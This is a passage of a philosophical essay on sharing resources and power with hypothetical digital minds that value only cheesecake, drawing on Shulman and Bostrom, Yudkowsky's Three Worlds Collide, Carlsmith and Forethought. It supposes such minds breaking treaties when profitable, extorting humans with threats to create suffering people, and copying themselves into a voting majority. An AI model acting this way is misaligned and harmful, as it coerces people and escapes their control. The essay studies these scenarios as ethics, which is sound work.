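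The baker would refuse the change because it would lead to less cheesecake. The new mind would probably be glad of the change afterwards, but that does little to justify it, since a human rewritten as a baker would be just as glad. We couldn't get the baker's consent by making the change gradually either, because it would refuse the first step.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* asks whether it would be wrong to engineer the preferences of minds that nobody has made yet so that they consent to an arrangement that protects humans. Many people would object to doing this to a child, but Shulman and Bostrom point out two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no default. And a digital mind might have no deeper inclinations for the engineered ones to suppress, whereas a child might grow up thwarted or guilty. Both points are reasonable, but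 neither helps to justify rewriting the baker. The baker already exists, so the default is to leave it as it is, and the new preferences would displace the only thing it wants.

The case for rewriting a mind's values is stronger when the mind is miserable. A cheesecake mind that can never have cheesecake, and has a welfare of −50, would still refuse to want something else. A hedonist would presumably override the refusal. Someone who gives weight to autonomy could first try to relieve the mind's pain without changing its goal.

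### Why forced friendship isn't friendship

Instead of rewriting the bakers, humans could order them to make friends and go to concerts. This would achieve very little, even for a pluralist, because friendship involves caring about someone for their own sake. A threat can give a baker a reason to ask after its neighbour's health, but not a reason to care about the answer. The policy would also reduce both cheesecake production and the bakers' welfare.

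Compelling the behavior also fails to produce love, play or the enjoyment of music, but it can produce some other goods on a pluralist's list. A pupil who learns geometry only to avoid detention still knows geometry, and a baker that pays its debts only because of the courts has still paid them. Children forced to take piano lessons sometimes come to love the piano because they have other interests that the music can appeal to, but the baker has no other interests.

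This argument doesn't apply to rewriting, since a rewritten mind would really want friends. But a pluralist may gain little from that in MIXED, where ten billion humans already have friends and orchestras. Someone who thinks one thriving musical culture is enough would gain nothing by rewriting the bakers. Someone who always wants more music would, and must either explain why it would be wrong to rewrite the bakers to get it or accept that it wouldn't be.

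### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate some points in metaethics. In it, a human ship meets two alien species, one weaker than humanity, on which humans could impose their values, and one far stronger, which could impose its values on humans.

The weaker species, the Babyeaters, eats its own children. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew learn that a parent may spawn a hundred young, of whom about one survives. The young have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The practice began to prevent starvation. The Babyeaters could now use technology to have one child each, but they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life, and their word for "good" literally means eating children. They also love their children, value honour and friendship, and have given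 up war.

One of the crew wonders whether humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The ship's expert on alien psychology warns that succeeding might be worse than failing. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to believe that they had done something so terrible, they would hunt down and exterminate their own species. Persuasion could therefore lead to their extinction, even though it looks like the most respectful option in the table.

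The stronger species, the Superhappies, feel no pain, and they are as appalled by human suffering as the humans are by the eating of children. They propose a compromise, which *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* summarises. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, and Babyeaters would stop eating children who can suffer. Each species would also adopt some of the others' values, so the Superhappies would acquire art and humour, and humans would come to want to eat infants that had never been conscious. The Babyeaters reject the offer, and the Superhappies intend to change them anyway.

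In one of the story's two endings, humanity submits to the Superhappies. In the other, which Yudkowsky calls the true ending, the crew destroy a star to cut the Superhappies off from Earth, although they can't evacuate most of the fifteen billion people who live near it. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the ending in which humanity submits was better. People who discuss the story online aren't a representative sample, but evidently not everyone would sacrifice billions of people to keep human nature as it is.

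If being sure they are right entitles humans to override the Babyeaters, it also entitles the Superhappies to override humans. Humans might say that pain teaches courage and gives life depth, but the Babyeaters defend the winnowing in a similar way. We therefore need a principle for when to override others' values that doesn't depend on who is applying it.

The most obvious reason to interfere is to prevent harm to others. The Babyeaters' children are victims who beg for their lives, so outsiders may rescue them. But human children also suffer without having agreed to it, so the Superhappies' complaint is more than a difference in taste. One reader of the story suggested switching human pain off by default and letting anyone who wants it switch it back on. This would answer the complaint about children without changing any adult who objects. Similarly, humans could rescue the young Babyeaters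 and leave the adults' poetry about sacrifice alone. Harm to others justifies as much interference as the victims need, which may be a lot, but it can't justify making humans want to eat infants, because that wouldn't rescue anyone.

That last change comes from blending values, which isn't much fairer than conquest if one side sets the terms. Another reader asked what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction. If each meeting moved them a tenth of the remaining distance towards eating babies, they would be more than halfway there after seven. Choosing the weights is also a problem. If we blended the values in MIXED in proportion to population, everyone would end up caring 99.9% about cheesecake. If each kind of mind counted equally, the cheesecake minds could gain influence by splitting into many kinds, each with a slightly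 different recipe.

### Harmful values and worthless ones

Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew find it much harder than you might expect to say why eating babies is wrong. It becomes easier if we ask who has a complaint, because the eaten children do. Nobody has a complaint like theirs against a mind that makes cheesecake in its own kitchen from its own ingredients. We may think the galaxy could have held something better, but the people who would have lived those better lives don't exist.

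The total view does not allow this distinction, since it treats missing welfare like lost welfare. Most people draw it, which explains why they would intervene against Babyeaters but not against stamp collectors.

A worthless goal can still lead to harm. Minds that want only cheesecake don't care about cows for their own sake, and their dairies across whole planets might hold trillions of miserable cows. Humans could then rightly insist on better barns or cow-free milk, and neither demand would require the minds to want anything other than cheesecake.

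### Being nicer than a paperclip maximiser

Humans already have an ethic for living with people whose values they don't share. Carlsmith (2024, *Being nicer than Clippy*) thinks this ethic doesn't treat law-abiding lovers of paperclips as a major problem. In his view, discussions of AI risk can make it seem that humans differ from Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, only in what they would fill the universe with. A sufficiently powerful utilitarian would also take us apart for our atoms, to make hedonium, but most humans wouldn't do that to anyone. Carlsmith asks what this niceness consists of.

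He answers that nice agents give some weight to other agents' preferences as such. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever they do with their planet. He doesn't think preferences are all that matters, partly because some preferences are sadistic. But he thinks we should be the sort of agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they learned they were about to create us. We wouldn't kill or enslave them, and we would help them on their own terms when that took few resources, which for cheesecake minds might mean sharing a cattle vaccine.

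Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and cooperative, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. A liberal society lets them do this, just as it lets other people collect stamps or listen to noise music. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Most axiologies imply meddling preferences, because they rank whole worlds, including what people do in their own backyards.

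Carlsmith applies the same idea to aliens. If a human woke up in a peaceful civilisation that made only paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that the human should mostly leave it alone. He points out that when Yudkowsky wants his audience to favour intervention, his examples are eaten children or something like factory farming, not a dull use of resources.

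The sect then becomes richer and better coordinated than everyone else, and it gains most of the power by lawful means. Other people keep backyards that are enormous by today's standards, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty territory than like being invaded. We may compete with the sect for the galaxies, but we may not use the violence that would be justified against someone trying to kill us.

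This seems right about the sect, but the cheesecake minds are more dangerous. Carlsmith stipulates that the sect will always respect the law. Cheesecake minds keep a treaty only while keeping it gets them more cheesecake than breaking it would. A liberal society can include people who obey the law for selfish reasons, as long as it can enforce the law. Enforcement may be difficult when cheesecake minds outnumber everyone else a thousand to one.

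Carlsmith acknowledges that the ethic is far from settled, since it is often unclear what belongs to whom, or whether we could tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. Tolerance also isn't enough for a pluralist, because a future could respect everybody's property and still contain no love, joy or even consciousness.

A commenter called tailcalled raises a more basic difficulty. Parents cross a child's boundaries when they choose its meals or have it vaccinated, and we distinguish this from abuse by asking whether it harms the child. If harm is the test, an ethic of boundaries can't avoid disputes about what is good for whom, though it may only need to settle the worst cases.

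Carlsmith also asks whom we should include when we decide how to share power. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very advanced AI should do what humans would collectively want after ideal reflection. Carlsmith thinks that the reasons for consulting all humans, such as fairness, would plausibly apply to any AIs who are moral patients and already live among us, however odd their values. Wei Dai objects that we should keep our options open, because we can hand over power later if we conclude that we should. Carlsmith replies that a few programmers could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity. Wei Dai answers that excluding people would invite conflict, since it would take away power they already have, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. The point about conflict also supports including the cheesecake minds in MIXED, since they already run planets.

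### Dividing the resources

We may be able to give both sides most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They say that on the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. They also say that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because the future could be so rich.

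The first figure is correct if welfare is proportional to resources. The second depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value to humans. Suppose there are 10²⁰ units of resources, and humans value the base-10 logarithm of the number they get. Having everything is worth 20 to them, and 0.01%, or 10¹⁶ units, is worth 16. They keep 80% of the value, and the loss on the total view is 0.01%. To keep 90% on this scale, humans would need 1% of the resources, or the total would have to be 10⁴⁰ units. If the value humans get from resources levels off faster than a logarithm, 90% is easy to reach.

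These percentages also depend on how many units we treat as having zero value. The calculation uses one unit for all of humanity. If we instead use 10¹³ units, enough to give ten billion people the 1,000 units each that a human used in the earlier comparison, the small share keeps only three-sevenths of the value, or about 43%. But that share, 10¹⁶ units, would still give each person a million units, a thousand times what a human used in that comparison, so it is hard to see them as badly off.

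On the original figures, both sides should prefer this division to fighting over everything. If losing is worth zero, humans do better by accepting 0.01% unless their chance of winning is above 80%. A total utilitarian on the other side does better by accepting the rest unless the humans' chance is below 0.01%. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything.

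Fighting is also a poor way to find out who is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to think that people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win.

### When both sides want everything

The calculation works because the humans are nearly satisfied long before they own the galaxy. Cheesecake minds that want as much cheesecake as possible aren't like that, and neither are total utilitarians, so no division of resources between these two gives both nearly everything they want. If they split the resources equally, each gets 50% of what it wants, the same as it would expect from a coin toss for the whole. A side that gets 0.01% loses 99.99% of the value. Peace still saves whatever a war would destroy. If fighting used up a tenth of the resources, a side with an even chance of winning would expect 45% of what it wants, compared with 50% from an equal split.

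Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses when people with different moral views can gain by trading. If most people wanted a pleasant human civilisation and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Groups can also gain if they care about different places or times, or if they find a "hybrid good" that serves both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have plenty of both.

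Happy bakers might be a hybrid good. Suppose an unfeeling oven makes slightly more cheesecake than a blissful baker who uses the same resources. A total utilitarian could offer to make up the difference if the cheesecake minds kept the bakers. If keeping the bakers meant 1% less cheesecake, the minds would still get 99% of what they wanted, and the utilitarian would get the 9 × 10¹⁴ points of welfare in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE. But on the earlier assumption about the best use of resources, the utilitarian could get slightly more welfare than that by taking 1% of the resources, so the hybrid is no improvement on dividing them. Forethought expects this pattern when two views both always want more and each has a very particular idea of the best use of resources. A compromise is then unlikely to give them much more than they would get by each using their own share.

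The timing of a bargain may matter too. Forethought suggests that people might settle now for the things they need most, but that once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources. If so, humans have a reason to agree on a division before they get used to such wealth.

### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Bob may well think the world would have been better without her, whether or not he gives in.

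Cheesecake minds would be good at making threats. They could threaten to create a billion humans in agony unless we gave them our cream, and they would have no qualms about doing it. We could threaten to burn their cheesecakes. Doing so would hurt far fewer people, but most of us would be reluctant even to destroy the bakers' happiness. Forethought notes that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to those who are more willing.

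Carrying out a few threats could undo the benefits of trade. If 1% of all resources went into punishing people who refused to give in, and each unit did 99 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the future would have no net value. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the problem in depth, and doubts whether every party would accept and maintain a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. Anyone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness should therefore be prepared to give up a lot of trade to prevent extortion.

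### One vote per mind

Majority rule won't protect the humans in MIXED, who have 0.1% of the votes. The cheesecake minds could vote to turn concert halls into dairies without hating the humans. Majorities can also forbid things that matter greatly to a minority. As Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out, most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy.

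Dividing resources equally would be no safer. In MIXED, if each human needs 1,000 units and each cheesecake mind needs one, 2 × 10¹³ units would keep everyone alive. An equal division would give each mind about two units, which is twice what a cheesecake mind needs, but every human would starve.

Copying makes things worse because a group can copy itself into a majority. A million cheesecake minds would outnumber ten billion humans within two weeks if they and their copies each made one copy a day. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They think that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, we would probably introduce quotas or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates.

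A shared vote removes the incentive to copy yourself before an election, but it is hard on the copies. A mind that shares one vote with ten thousand others may have lived independently for years and come to disagree with all of them. Nor does it count for less because it is a copy, since on Shulman and Bostrom's principles, how a mind came into existence makes no difference to its moral status. The better defence of a shared vote is that voting is a way of making decisions together, and nobody should be able to buy more votes by buying hardware.

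Rights raise the same difficulty. Tailcalled points out that somebody could mass-produce the simplest mind whose boundaries we have to respect until the copies filled the available space. Clearing them out would then be wrong, so a society that wants to be nice to every mind has to limit how quickly anyone can make new ones. Such a limit is easier to justify than rewriting existing minds, because it doesn't change what any of them want.
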